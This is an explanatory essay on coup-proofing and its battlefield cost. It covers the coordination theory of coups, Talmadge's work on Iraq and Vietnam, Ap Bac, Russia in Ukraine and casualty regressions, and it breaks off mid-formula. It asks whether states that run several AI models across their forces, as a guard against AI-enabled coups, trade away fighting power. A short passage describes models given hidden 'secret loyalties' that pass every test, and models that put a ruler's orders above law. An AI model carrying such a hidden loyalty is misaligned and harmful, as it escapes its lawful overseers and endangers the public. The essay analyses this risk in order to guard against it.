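# The battlefield cost of coup-proofing, and of mixing AI models across an armed force

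## Background: coups, coup-proofing and AI-operated forces

A coup is an illegal, usually quick attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to seize executive power. Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for the precautions that rulers who fear a coup take against their own armies. A ruler may set up a second army to watch the first, give key commands to relatives, or keep units from training together. Many scholars of civil-military relations, the study of how governments control their soldiers, hold that armies under such precautions tend to fight worse. The same trade-off between preventing coups and fighting well may arise if AI systems ever direct military units, because some researchers want states to divide that work among several AI systems to protect against coups.

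### Coups, mutinies and civil wars

The definition above is close to the one that Powell and Thyne (2011) drew up in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* after comparing fourteen earlier studies. The target has to be the chief executive, the perpetrators have to belong to the state apparatus, and the attempt has to be illegal and out in the open, so plots and rumours do not count. An attempt can count even if nobody dies, and most attempts cause no deaths. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet coup of 1991 therefore failed, because its leaders kept Mikhail Gorbachev out of power for only three days. A coup can have foreign help, so the overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 counts, because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA played a part. The removal of Idi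 Amin in Uganda in 1979 does not count, because the Tanzanian army carried it out.

In a mutiny, soldiers also defy lawful authority together, but they want something other than political power. *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018* (Schiel, Powell and Faulkner, 2022) counts 159 of them. In January 2017, soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire seized Bouaké, the country's second-largest city, and demanded bonuses, better pay and better living conditions. Three more mutinies followed that year, and to end them the government promised some 8,500 soldiers the equivalent of $19,000 each. A mutiny can become a coup within days, as a small one did in Mali in 2012, when Captain Amadou Sanogo and his supporters left their barracks at Kati for the capital and removed the government.

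Challengers in a civil war come from outside the government, whereas coup-makers already work inside it, as Sudduth (2016) explains in *Coup-proofing and civil war*. A ruler's remedies for the two threats conflict, because an army strong enough to beat rebels is also strong enough to overthrow him.

### Why each commander waits for the others

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the common views of a coup as a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. The book covers coup attempts made around the world between 1950 and 2000, and looks closely at seven in Ghana.

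Take a capital with two battalions, under commanders A and B. Both men dislike the president, and a coup works only if both battalions move. Give each commander 5 points for a successful coup, 0 for staying in barracks, and −10 for moving alone, which means prison or worse. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

| | B joins | B stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A 5, B 5 | A −10, B 0 |
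| **A stays in barracks** | A 0, B −10 | A 0, B 0 |

If A thinks that B will join with probability p, then joining is worth 5p − 10(1 − p), or 15p − 10, and staying is worth nothing. A should join only if p is above two-thirds. B faces the same calculation about A. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both join and one where both stay. Two men who would each welcome the coup may therefore do nothing for years because neither is sure enough that the other will join. A can't safely ask B, because if B is loyal, or merely frightened, A may be shot for asking.

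Suppose the plotters also need a third battalion, and the payoffs stay the same. A thinks each of the other two commanders is 80 per cent likely to join, and he treats their choices as independent. That likelihood was enough when he needed only one partner, but the chance that both join is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. This is just short of the two-thirds he needs, so he stays in barracks.

Real armies have many more units, and the winners of a coup may purge officers who sat it out. So officers try to guess which side will prevail, and plotters try to steer the guess. This is why plotters head for the radio station. A broadcast can persuade each officer that nearly the whole army already supports the coup, and he knows that his colleagues have heard it too. According to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of the book, Singh calls this "making a fact". Opponents of a coup can use the same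 method. During the Soviet coup, Boris Yeltsin's camp spread the impression that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose troops were deserting them. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

In the model of *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, a regime that survives one coup attempt may be safe for a long time afterwards, however unhappy its officers become, because each officer now expects that no other will rebel.

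Some readers of Singh doubt that beliefs decide so much. Sutton finds the Ghanaian cases convincing but points out that the theory needs officers who care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own politics. Sutton also notes that the statistical support rests on two facts, that senior officers succeed more often and that plotters succeed more often in countries that have already had successful coups. Senior officers may simply command more troops. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* mentions a coup that collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than messaging. These are fair objections to the claim that coordination explains nearly everything, but they weaken the two-battalion example less. Loyalty and firepower would change the numbers in the table, but a commander would still have to guess what the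 other will do.

### How rulers coup-proof

Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examined how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria kept their officers from overthrowing them. Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded, so the rulers' survival needed explaining. Quinlivan found five practices that all three regimes shared.

Rulers who fear a coup fill the posts that plotters would have to capture with people tied to them by family, tribe or religion. Saddam Hussein drew on men from his home town of Tikrit and married two of his daughters to important officials. The size of the trusted group limits this practice. Syria's president Hafez al-Asad belonged to the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 per cent of the population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, there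 would be 13.7 of them for every thousand Syrians, while a state putting down serious internal conflict may need as many as 20 per thousand. A trusted minority cannot both guard the palace and fill a large field army, so the ruler has to arm people he does not trust.

A ruler who fears a coup can therefore set up a parallel force, an armed body outside the regular army's command that could fight it. This is called counterbalancing, and each such body is a counterweight. A counterweight must be loyal, heavily armed and close enough to engage disloyal troops near the seat of government, but it need not be able to win a civil war. It should report to the ruler through some channel other than the defence ministry. Saudi planners in the 1970s sent the regular army to military cities on the country's edges and placed garrisons of the National Guard, which recruits from tribes loyal to the royal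 family, between the army and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from a single brigade in 1980 to twenty-eight during the war with Iran. By then it was too big to recruit only from the inner circle, and after the 1991 Gulf War Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard to protect him from several threats, including the Republican Guard.

In Syria, counterweight forces both threatened the ruler and protected him. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that made up the largest force in Damascus. Asad came to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him and brought the Special Forces and part of an armoured division into the capital to reinforce his Republican Guard. The two sides faced each other for weeks, until the brothers met and Rifaat gave way.

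All three regimes also ran several security agencies with overlapping duties, which spied on the army and on one another and reported separately to the ruler. Iraq's regime had learned the danger of relying on a single agency in 1973, when the head of its only security organisation nearly succeeded in a coup.

Fourth, the rulers trained their regular officers well, at least technically. Quinlivan reasons that a skilled officer will see how much force he needs to beat the parallel units, and will therefore want more regiments in the plot. Each extra conspirator is another person who might refuse or talk, as with the third battalion in the example above. The last practice is paying for all of this, which oil made easier for Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

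Sudduth's review of the later literature adds frequent rotation of commanders, purges, and limits on joint exercises and on communication between branches, all of which make it harder for officers to act together. Sudduth uses "coup-proofing" only for steps that reduce the army's ability to stage a coup. This excludes higher pay and budgets, which may win goodwill but also strengthen the people who might rebel.

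Coup-proofing is less certain to prevent coups than the survival of these three regimes suggests. In the statistical work that Sudduth reviews, a large paramilitary force relative to the regular army is associated with fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups. The same study found no effect from the number of rival military organisations.

### Military effectiveness and combined arms

Military effectiveness is how well a force turns its people, money and equipment into fighting power, not how much of each it has. The Soviet army beat Finland in 1940 through superior numbers, but few would call it effective given its losses. Iraq's Popular Army, a party militia, had perhaps 650,000 members at one point in the war with Iran, but Quinlivan records that its units frequently collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

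The Popular Army lacked skill in combined arms, which means using infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft together so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. In an attack on a village with dug-in defenders, tanks can cross open ground under fire, but men with anti-tank missiles hidden in the houses can destroy them. Infantry can clear the houses but will not survive crossing the open ground under machine-gun fire. Artillery can force the machine gunners to take cover, but it has to stop just before the attackers arrive, because if it stops two minutes early the gunners will be back at their weapons, and if it stops two minutes late it will kill its own side. Aircraft can hit the reserves behind the village, provided the pilots know where friendly troops are.

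In combined-arms fighting, the value of each arm depends on timing, which requires people in different units to talk to each other, train together and trust what they hear. Before 1914, most armies kept their arms in small units that had a single type of weapon and little contact with the rest. They learned in the First World War that infantry and artillery had to work together in every attack. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to dislike these habits, because commanders who can coordinate a barrage with an assault can also work together to organize a coup.

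### How far armed forces are from AI operation

An AI-operated force is one in which AI systems, rather than soldiers, direct and carry out most of the units' actions under human political authority. On the public evidence, no state was close to having one in late 2026. AI has advanced furthest in headquarters work, especially in finding and listing targets. In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that sorts intelligence for human operators. According to an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), staff could once process fewer than a hundred targets a day, image-recognition software raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude, a language model from Anthropic, raised it to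 5,000. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan 2026) reports that the systems Lavender and Habsora helped Israeli forces in Gaza go from fifty new targets a year to a hundred a day. Outsiders cannot tell how accurate those targets were.

AI's role in planning is harder to establish. Claude was reportedly involved in the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but what it did remains unclear.

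The United States already buys AI models from several providers. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan treats this as insurance against any one product failing, without reference to coups. Even so, a military can quickly come to depend on a single provider. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because of limits the company had set on military use, and less than a day later American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude as they began operations against Iran.

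Machines that move and shoot are much further behind. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of unmanned systems a year, mostly small drones that a pilot flies using a camera feed. Software can now keep a drone on its chosen target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. By one estimate from March 2025, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. But Steckler found that every such system still needs at least one human pilot, and that the best object-recognition software loses about 30 per cent of its performance when it runs on the small computers a drone can carry. Swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves remain immature. In January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian drone-software firm called the state of the art "overstated".

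Sullivan stresses how fast armed forces are adopting AI and Steckler stresses how much slows them down, but Sullivan is mostly looking at software in headquarters and Steckler at autonomous machines. Steckler also expects that a total war against an equal opponent would remove most of the obstacles, though not the shortage of factories and components. AI-operated forces are therefore worth reasoning about in advance, though there is no firm date for their arrival.

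### The question

An AI-operated force would change the problem that coup plotters face. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, points out that even dictators need many people to carry out their orders, and that any of them may refuse. Replacing soldiers with AI systems would remove that check. A head of state might insist on systems that put his orders above the law. Or someone with access to a system's development might give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its lawful superiors, which could go undetected in every test and appear only after deployment.

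If copies of one model ran all three battalions, the battalions' choices would no longer be independent. A model here is one trained AI system, defined by its learned parameters, and its copies will tend to respond alike to the same order in the same circumstances. The 64 per cent would therefore rise back towards 80, and a plotter who could privately test the order on one copy would learn most of what he needed to know about the rest. The similarity can also protect the state, since a model that dependably refuses unlawful orders would refuse them in every battalion. But the doubt that holds human plotters back may vanish. Running different models in different units, which Forethought's call for several providers would allow, might restore that doubt, because a plotter would have to win over or corrupt each model separately. The units would still have to fight together, however, with artillery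 that stops on time and aircraft that can locate their own side. If different models cooperate worse than copies of one, a state that mixes them would give up fighting power for safety from coups, much as Saddam's Iraq did. A state with a dangerous enemy would then have a strong reason to choose a single model and accept the risk of a coup.

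## How coup-proofing weakens an army in battle

Most of what follows on the mechanisms comes from the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), her doctoral dissertation, divides an army's fighting power into three tasks. Units have to hold together under fire. Soldiers have to know basic tactics, such as how to use cover and site a machine gun. Different kinds of unit also have to carry out complex operations together, mainly combined arms. An army may manage one task and fail at the next. Iran's revolutionary volunteers in the 1980s held together well enough to make suicidal massed attacks on Iraqi lines, but never learned to do much else.

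Talmadge attributes these differences to how rulers manage officer promotions, training, command and the sharing of information. Her later book, *The Dictator's Army* (2015), uses the same four categories.

### Promotion

A ruler who fears a coup appoints commanders he trusts, as Saddam Hussein did with men from Tikrit. Talmadge argues that many such rulers also hold back officers because they are good at fighting. An officer who wins battles earns the loyalty of his troops and the respect of his colleagues, so others would expect him to find followers if he turned on the ruler. In the two-battalion example, a famous general makes each commander more confident that the other will join.

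The evidence for this stronger claim comes mainly from South Vietnam, which Talmadge (2016) studies in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*. In 1957 the head of the American advisory mission complained that the army relieved officers who were doing their jobs efficiently and moved them elsewhere. General Tran Van Don later explained that President Nguyen Van Thieu kept good men out of leading posts because he feared they would mount a coup. In Iraq, Saddam promoted some lieutenant colonels straight to major general and gave them divisions of about 15,000 men each, although they had never held the commands in between.

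A commander who has never moved several battalions at once is likely to plan an attack badly, and when the plan goes wrong he has no experience to draw on. His soldiers may also guess that he was promoted for loyalty, and if they think he'll waste their lives, they take fewer risks on his orders. An army that promotes on merit at least dismisses some bad commanders after they lose battles, but a ruler who values loyalty has little reason to dismiss a loyal commander for losing.

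Rulers who guard against coups still sometimes want competent officers. In 1980 an Iraqi division commander told Saddam that a capable officer had missed promotion to brigade commander only because he didn't belong to the ruling Ba'th party. Saddam approved the promotion, but only after a long discussion of whether the man could be trusted.

### Training

Talmadge finds that rulers who fear a coup restrict training, whereas Quinlivan thought they train their officers well so that the officers understand the risks of a coup. An exercise improves skills that plotters could use. It also gives them a pretext for moving units, because a column of tanks with live ammunition on the road to the capital looks much the same whether its crews are training or attempting a coup. So these rulers ban live firing or limit how many units may exercise together, above all near the capital.

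If a ruler bans only large exercises, Talmadge expects the army to keep its small-unit skills but lose the ability to combine arms, because soldiers can learn that only in exercises that bring the arms together. For example, infantry who have never advanced behind their own shellfire will hang back from it out of fear and reach the enemy too late to benefit from it.

Many rulers restrict much more than that. In the first half of 1969, 66 per cent of South Vietnam's manoeuvre battalions did no training at all, and only 4 per cent did a month or more. The Americans had made training a top priority and paid for the facilities, so a lack of money does not explain this. Iraq's Popular Army gave its men about two months of training, mostly with small arms. Saddam sent few officers abroad to learn to use their new weapons because he feared they would return from the Soviet Union as communists.

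Quinlivan and Talmadge may both be partly right, since a ruler can let tank crews master their tanks but never let the regiment practise with the artillery. For Iraq, though, Talmadge has better evidence, from recordings of Saddam's meetings. In one, Saddam told his generals that the army had gone to war without the training it needed.

### Command

Rulers who fear a coup keep military decisions for themselves, because an officer who needs permission to move a battalion cannot easily use it against them. They also often move officers from post to post so that none builds a following. Saddam decided in advance how badly outnumbered a unit had to be before it could retreat, and created a Punishment Corps behind the front to enforce the rule. He even set the size of individual trenches, according to *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* (Bharadvaj and Woods, 2022).

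The most obvious effect is delay. Every request has to go up through each headquarters, and the answer has to come back down, while the enemy keeps moving. The staff in the capital also have more decisions to make than they can handle, about ground they can't see. Officers get used to waiting for orders. In South Vietnam they stayed passive long after the death of President Ngo Dinh Diem, who had set up a personal chain of command from his palace to the divisions. Frequently rotating commanders also weakens units, because soldiers hold together under fire partly out of trust in a commander they know.

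### Information

Coup plotters have to talk to each other, and they can do it in the same meetings where officers discuss the enemy. Iranian officers who had fled the country said that three officers from different branches could not meet without expecting someone to report them. In South Vietnam, informers from a secret political party run by Diem's brother served on the staffs of senior commanders, and some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staffs.

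Fear also distorts the reports that reach the ruler. After Saddam's fall, one Iraqi general explained that commanders hid their losses because an officer who admitted failure risked execution, and so they got no reinforcements. Senior officers later recalled that they often got news of the front from the media before they heard from their own commanders. This makes centralised command much worse. Some central control might work with accurate reports, but the one man allowed to decide hears mostly what his officers think he wants to hear.

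### Two armies in one war

Talmadge counts parallel forces as part of command arrangements, but they harm an army differently from centralisation, which slows it down. When a ruler keeps two parallel forces, nobody below the ruler can give orders to both.

Iraq's Popular Army took its orders from outside the defence ministry, and the Republican Guard reported only to Saddam. South Vietnam kept its airborne troops, marines and rangers under separate chains of command, so that if one turned on the president he could call on the others. Revolutionary Iran had a regular army and the Revolutionary Guards, each with its own budget, recruiting and intelligence service. Its leaders announced a joint command in 1982, but the two forces were never really integrated, and their officers went on clashing until the last year of the war with Iraq.

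When two such forces fight side by side, an enemy can attack at the boundary between them while each waits for the other to respond. If each also buys its own radios and guns, they may be unable to talk to each other or share ammunition. They also compete for good people. When Saddam built up the Republican Guard in the late 1980s, he took the best officers from the regular army, which probably weakened the units they left.

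A ruler with a strong enough counterweight, such as a palace guard, might in principle let his regular army train and communicate freely. Talmadge doubts that many rulers would rely on a counterweight, because a palace guard can't be sure of beating a good professional army.

### How an attack fails

Suppose a coup-proofed army attacks the village described earlier, where tanks and infantry must cross open ground while artillery keeps the defenders under cover. The attack starts at, say, 9.00, and the guns will stop at 9.20, when the infantry should reach the first houses.

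At 9.05 the tanks on the left meet a flooded ditch that nobody had scouted and need fifteen minutes to get round it. Their commander can speak to his own regiment but may not talk to the infantry on his right, so the infantry walk on without tanks. At 9.10 the infantry commander notices that the tanks are missing. He wants to halt and keep the guns firing for another fifteen minutes.

He may not halt without permission. His request has to pass through brigade, division and corps to the capital, and the answer has to come back the same way. If each of the eight steps takes five minutes, he will have his answer at 9.50. The guns could still save him if they kept firing, but they belong to a parallel force and he cannot call them. Only the ruler's staff can give orders to both, and his request has not reached them when the guns stop on schedule at 9.20. The machine gunners return to their weapons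 while the infantry are still on open ground in front of them.

That evening the brigade commander, who owes his post to his cousin, falsely reports that his men hold the edge of the village. His superiors in the capital believe him and send the reserves elsewhere. The attack stalled even though nobody ran away and every weapon worked. In an army without these restrictions, the tank commander would have called the infantry, the infantry commander would have called the artillery, and the attack would have resumed fifteen minutes late.

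On 2 January 1963 the South Vietnamese army attacked the hamlets around Ap Bac, in the Mekong Delta. About 1,200 men with thirteen armoured carriers, helicopters and artillery faced some 350 lightly armed Viet Cong, the communist forces in the South. Colonel Bui Dinh Dam, who had just taken over the 7th Division after a career in administration, planned to close in from three sides, but he commanded only the battalion coming from the north. He could not give orders to the armoured carriers or to the Civil Guard, a local force attacking from the south, because both belonged to the province chief, who answered to the interior department.

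The Viet Cong let the Civil Guard come within thirty yards before they fired, immediately wounding its commander and killing his deputy. An American adviser urged the leader of one task force to move around through a line of trees. The leader replied that the sector chief had ordered him to hold his position, and the adviser reported that he "either could not, or would not get permission" to move. Some of his men held their rifles above a dyke and fired without aiming. The artillery responded quickly, but its fire was sparse and inaccurate. The South Vietnamese lost about 63 killed and 109 wounded.

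Coup-proofing caused only part of this. Fog delayed the helicopters, intelligence officers had expected only about 150 defenders, and the Viet Cong were so well dug in that an adviser circling a few hundred feet above couldn't see them. Any army would have suffered there. But a force with four times as many men and far more firepower should have been able to adjust, and the divided command, the need for permission and the poor training made that harder.

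### Why rulers accept the cost

Several of these rulers knew that coup-proofing would weaken their armies. Talmadge's explanation starts from the difference between a state and its regime, the particular people and institutions that govern it. A foreign invasion threatens the state, but the regime decides how to organise the army, and it does so to guard against whatever most threatens its own survival.

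She expects a regime that faces both foreign enemies and plotters to put the plotters first. A coup can be over in hours, and a ruler who underestimates one rarely gets a second chance. Insurgencies and protests usually take far longer, and even a full-scale war tends to leave some time to adapt before the enemy nears the capital. A ruler should loosen his grip only when he becomes convinced that the foreign enemy is the greater danger to him personally, and then probably in only part of the army. The safest units to free are those stationed too far from the capital to overthrow him.

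This explanation can be made to fit any army after the fact. If a ruler keeps coup-proofing during an invasion, he must have feared plotters more, and if he stops, he must have feared the invader more. Talmadge seems to have recognized this problem. In 2011 she thought it hard, if not impossible, to predict which practices a leader would choose, but by 2016 she had two signs that an observer can check beforehand. The first is the strength of the regime's institutions, since governments built around one man or a group of officers are easier to overthrow than those run by an established party. The second is the country's history of coups and of conflict between rulers and officers.

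Both signs help identify countries where coup-proofing is likely, but they are less useful for predicting when a ruler will change course. Iraq had the same regime and the same history of coups in 1986 as in 1980, so the change there must have come from how Saddam saw the war.

### Iraq against Iran, 1980 to 1988

Saddam had helped his party plot its way to power, and he expected others to try the same. One of his generals recalled him saying that the army was "like a pet tiger". When he invaded Iran in September 1980, his army was organised mainly so that it would not threaten him. An Iraqi general quoted by Bharadvaj and Woods remembered nine divisions advancing along nine separate roads with no main line of attack. Some air force units thought they were preparing for an exercise until hours before the war, so their aircraft carried the wrong bombs and the wrong amount of fuel. Baghdad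 sent troops to fight for cities, where they took heavy losses, although roads and oil fields would have mattered more.

By mid-1982 Iran had won back most of the lost ground and invaded Iraq. That year Saddam dismissed the worst commanders of the Popular Army, began to promote men who had fought well, and had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance. The larger change came after February 1986, when Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. In meetings in July 1986 and March 1987, his generals persuaded him that he would never win by staying on the defensive, and that the Republican Guard could not attack unless he changed how he ran it. Talmadge documents the change under each of her headings.

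| | Most Iraqi units early in the war | Republican Guard from 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotion** | Party membership and ties to Tikrit counted most | Record in battle counted most, and Saddam removed incompetent friends and relatives |
| **Training** | Little of any kind | Units left the front to retrain, from squads up to whole corps, on full-size copies of Iranian positions |
| **Command** | Baghdad decided even minor moves, and officers changed posts often | Field commanders had more say, rotation ended, and Saddam recalled many political officers |
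| **Information** | Officers feared to talk to each other and hid their failures | Saddam lifted limits on communication between services, and information reached the field faster |

In April 1988 the Iraqis retook Faw in a large but rapid battle. Four more offensives between May and July drove the Iranians back across the border, and in August Iran accepted a ceasefire on terms much like those it had refused for six years.

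Iraq's improvement in 1986 is the strongest evidence for Talmadge's argument, because the country's ruler, political system and culture stayed the same, and it still had about a third of Iran's population. Many writers had blamed its earlier failures on Arab culture or dictatorship, neither of which had changed. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), Talmadge attributes the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats he faced. After the war he removed much of the leadership that had won it, which fits this explanation.

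Iraq's improvement has other possible explanations. A study from IDA, the American Institute for Defense Analyses, stresses that the war's length and casualties forced both sides to learn. But Iran fought for the same eight years and did not improve in the same way, so time alone was not enough. Iraqi officers had been telling Saddam since 1980 that the troops needed training, but he became willing to act on their advice only later. Foreign help and chemical weapons mattered too, though Iraq had used the weapons since 1983 without breaking the stalemate. Iran was also in worse shape by 1988, partly because of its own massed attacks. The political scientist Kenneth Pollack points out that the Guard's exercises and offensives followed heavily scripted plans. It may have learned to rehearse particular attacks very well without learning to improvise.

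Through all of this, Saddam kept the Guard, the regular army and the Popular Army under separate chains of command to the end of the war. Talmadge also dates the Special Republican Guard to the war's last years, earlier than Quinlivan does. The Republican Guard's success suggests that separate chains do less harm when one of the forces is big enough to fight a whole battle with its own tanks, infantry and artillery. Divided command did far more damage at Ap Bac, where units in the same attack answered to different chains of command.

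### South and North Vietnam

North and South Vietnam had similar populations, similar levels of wealth and the same colonial past, and politicians in both interfered heavily in the army. The South's leaders had to worry about coups almost from the start. In 1954 the chief of its general staff boasted that he could start one just by picking up the telephone, and in 1963 officers overthrew and killed President Diem. The North had a single ruling party whose leaders often held senior military posts, and it had no record of coup attempts.

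Hanoi put political officers into even small units, but in combat these officers answered to the military commander. Units met regularly to criticise their own performance, and officers could report bad news without ending their careers. This counts against Samuel Huntington's view in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that politicians get the best army by leaving officers alone. Talmadge concludes that the kind of interference matters more than the amount.

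Ideology and nationalism could also explain why the North fought better. The South's 1st Division helps separate these explanations from coup-proofing, because it had the same kind of recruits as the rest of the southern army and no communist indoctrination. It served near the northern border, where northern attacks were heaviest, and was too far from Saigon to threaten or protect the president. Its commander, Ngo Quang Truong, was a skilled officer with little interest in politics, who chose his battalion commanders for their records and trained them realistically. Talmadge judges that in the battles of 1968, 1971 and 1972 an observer could hardly have told the division from northern units.

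One division with an unusually good general is still a small sample, and Talmadge herself acknowledges that the 1st Division fought no better than the others in the final campaign of 1975. The Americans also tended to step in when southern units did badly, so Saigon was under less pressure to reform than it otherwise would have been.

### Russia in Ukraine

Many scholars thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed the same pattern. On 28 February, four days after it began, *Authoritarian Military Power*, a commentary from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, described small Russian units that fought without support and columns of vehicles that Ukrainian drones destroyed, apparently because no air defences travelled with them. Both were failures of combined arms. In May, Bharadvaj and Woods argued that all four of Talmadge's practices had hampered the invasion, and they compared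 Vladimir Putin to Saddam at length.

Both of Talmadge's signs are present in Russia, since one man dominates the state and officials attempted a coup as recently as 1991. But Bharadvaj and Woods support the parallel with detail about Iraq and say little about which Russian officers lost promotion or which units could not communicate with each other. The large, well-publicised exercises Russia held in the years before the war, such as Zapad in September 2021, also fit the parallel badly, because a ruler who greatly feared his army would be unlikely to allow them. The exercises may have been mostly for show, as Bharadvaj and Woods say of Iraqi displays, but that would need evidence.

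Other causes could have produced the same failures. Corruption diverts money meant for food, fuel and equipment, and hungry soldiers lose the will to fight. The Dickey Center counts corruption as a separate cause but also notes that dictators let their supporters steal to keep them loyal, so some corruption is a form of coup-proofing. Corruption explains missing supplies better than it explains why units fought alone.

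The effects of secrecy are harder to separate from those of coup-proofing. A ruler who wants to surprise his enemy has to hide the plan from his own battalions, even if he trusts them. Units that learn of a war at the last minute will carry the wrong loads and have no plan for working with their neighbours, as Iraq's air force found in 1980. If secrecy were the main cause, the problems should have eased within weeks, once every soldier knew that he was at war. Damage from years of promotion for loyalty and thin training would last much longer, but both commentaries were written too early for anyone to distinguish the two causes.

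Putin may also simply have planned badly, because he expected Ukraine to collapse within days. Bharadvaj and Woods would reply that a ruler who frightens his advisers gets bad plans, and they make a good case for this with Saddam. But leaders who don't fear their generals misjudge their enemies too. The Russian failures are compatible with Talmadge's account but add little support to it. Stronger evidence would require comparing units of the same army that lived under different rules, as she did for Iraq.

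## How large the battlefield cost is

Talmadge's comparisons explain how coup-proofing can make an attack fail, but they cover too few armies to show how much it weakens armies on average. Political scientists have also compared large numbers of battles and wars, and found that armies on bad terms with their rulers usually did worse than others. How much worse is harder to say, because each group of researchers counted something different.

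Most of the evidence comes from four studies. *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (Biddle and Long, 2004) compares the casualties of states that had recently had coups with those of states that had not. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) examines armies that rulers had divided into rival forces. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell, 2014) examines how often states with divided armies start disputes abroad. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge, 2018) studies whole wars rather than individual battles.

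| | Cases | Sign of trouble between ruler and army | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biddle and Long | 223 battles since 1900 | More coups than the opponent in the five years before the war | Attacker's casualties divided by defender's |
| Pilster and Böhmelt | Attackers and defenders in wars of 1967–99 | Number of separate ground forces, weighted by size | Attackers killed per defender killed |
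| Powell | 52,159 yearly pairings of states, 1970–2000 | The same count of ground forces | None in battle; how often a state starts a dispute |
| Narang and Talmadge | States in interstate wars over about a century | Thirteen questions about each army's place in politics | Victory or defeat in the war |

### Casualties after a coup

Biddle and Long used a list of battles that a private firm had compiled for the US Army, covering wars from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 to the Arab-Israeli war of 1982. For each battle they divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's, so a ratio of 2 means that the attacker lost two men for every one the defender lost. Democracies seem to fight well, and Biddle and Long wanted to know whether the cause was democracy itself or something that tends to come with it, such as reasonably good relations between the government and the army.

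They ran a regression, which estimates how the ratio changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. Besides coups, the factors were the attacker's share of the troops; tanks, guns and ground-attack flights per soldier; and each side's schooling, level of democracy and main religion, the last as a rough stand-in for culture.

The coefficient for an attacker with the worse coup record is 0.399. The regression works with the logarithm of the casualty ratio, so a coefficient of b multiplies the ratio itself by e^b, and e^0.399 is about 1.49. (This assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice. The article doesn't state the base, and with base 10 the multiplier would be 2.5.)

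Suppose two armies each attack a defended town. The first comes from a country with no recent coups, and it loses 1,000 men, as do the defenders. The second matches the first in numbers, weapons, schooling and every other variable in the regression, but officers in its country overthrew the government three years before the war. It can expect to lose about 1,490 men to inflict the same 1,000 casualties. The extra 490 men would fill three or four infantry companies.

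This estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.173, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 1,060 to 2,090 men. A general might never notice the difference at the low end of that range, but his losses would double at the high end.

By the same regression, an attacker whose people had as much schooling as the defender's would need almost six times as much schooling to cancel the effect of the coup, if the relationship holds that far. More soldiers would also help. If the second army were 50% larger than the first, both would lose the same fraction of their men. This estimate is rough because a larger army needs more officers and supplies, but a rich ruler might well consider the extra soldiers worth paying for.

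Coups seem to harm an army less when it defends than when it attacks. When the defender has the worse coup record, the attacker loses about 14 per cent fewer men, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gap between the estimates for attackers and defenders is small enough to be chance, though a real difference would make sense because attackers depend more on the coordination that coup-proofing damages.

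The regression accounts for 42 per cent of the variation in the casualty ratios. When Biddle and Long left out the religion variables, that fell to 8 per cent, so most of the variation has nothing to do with coups, at least as the regression measures them. The estimated harm from a coup also rose, from 49 to 70 per cent, which suggests that coups and religion overlap in the data. The two religious groupings that matter most cover few countries. One consists of American battles against Japan and North Korea, and the other of Israeli attacks on its Arab opponents. Something about those countries made a large difference, but Biddle and Long concede that it need not be culture.

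The estimated effect of democracy depended on what else was in the regression. When the regression included only troop numbers and weapons alongside democracy, a fully democratic attacker facing an autocracy lost about 20 per cent fewer men than an autocratic attacker facing a democracy. When it also included schooling, coups and religion, the democratic attacker lost about 44 per cent more. Democracies seem to have fought well because their soldiers were better educated, their armies were on better terms with the government, and they were mostly Western. Biddle and Long point out that democracy still deserves credit for those advantages if it produces them, but they leave open whether it does. The result for attackers with a coup record was more stable, keeping its sign and statistical significance in both versions of the regression that included it.

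### Armies divided into rival forces

A recent coup is only a symptom. Pilster and Böhmelt measured one of the precautions directly, by counting the ground forces in each country that could fight one another. A plain count would treat a palace guard of 500 men like a second army, so the count weights each force by its size. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of all ground troops that belong to each force, the effective number of forces is

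N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

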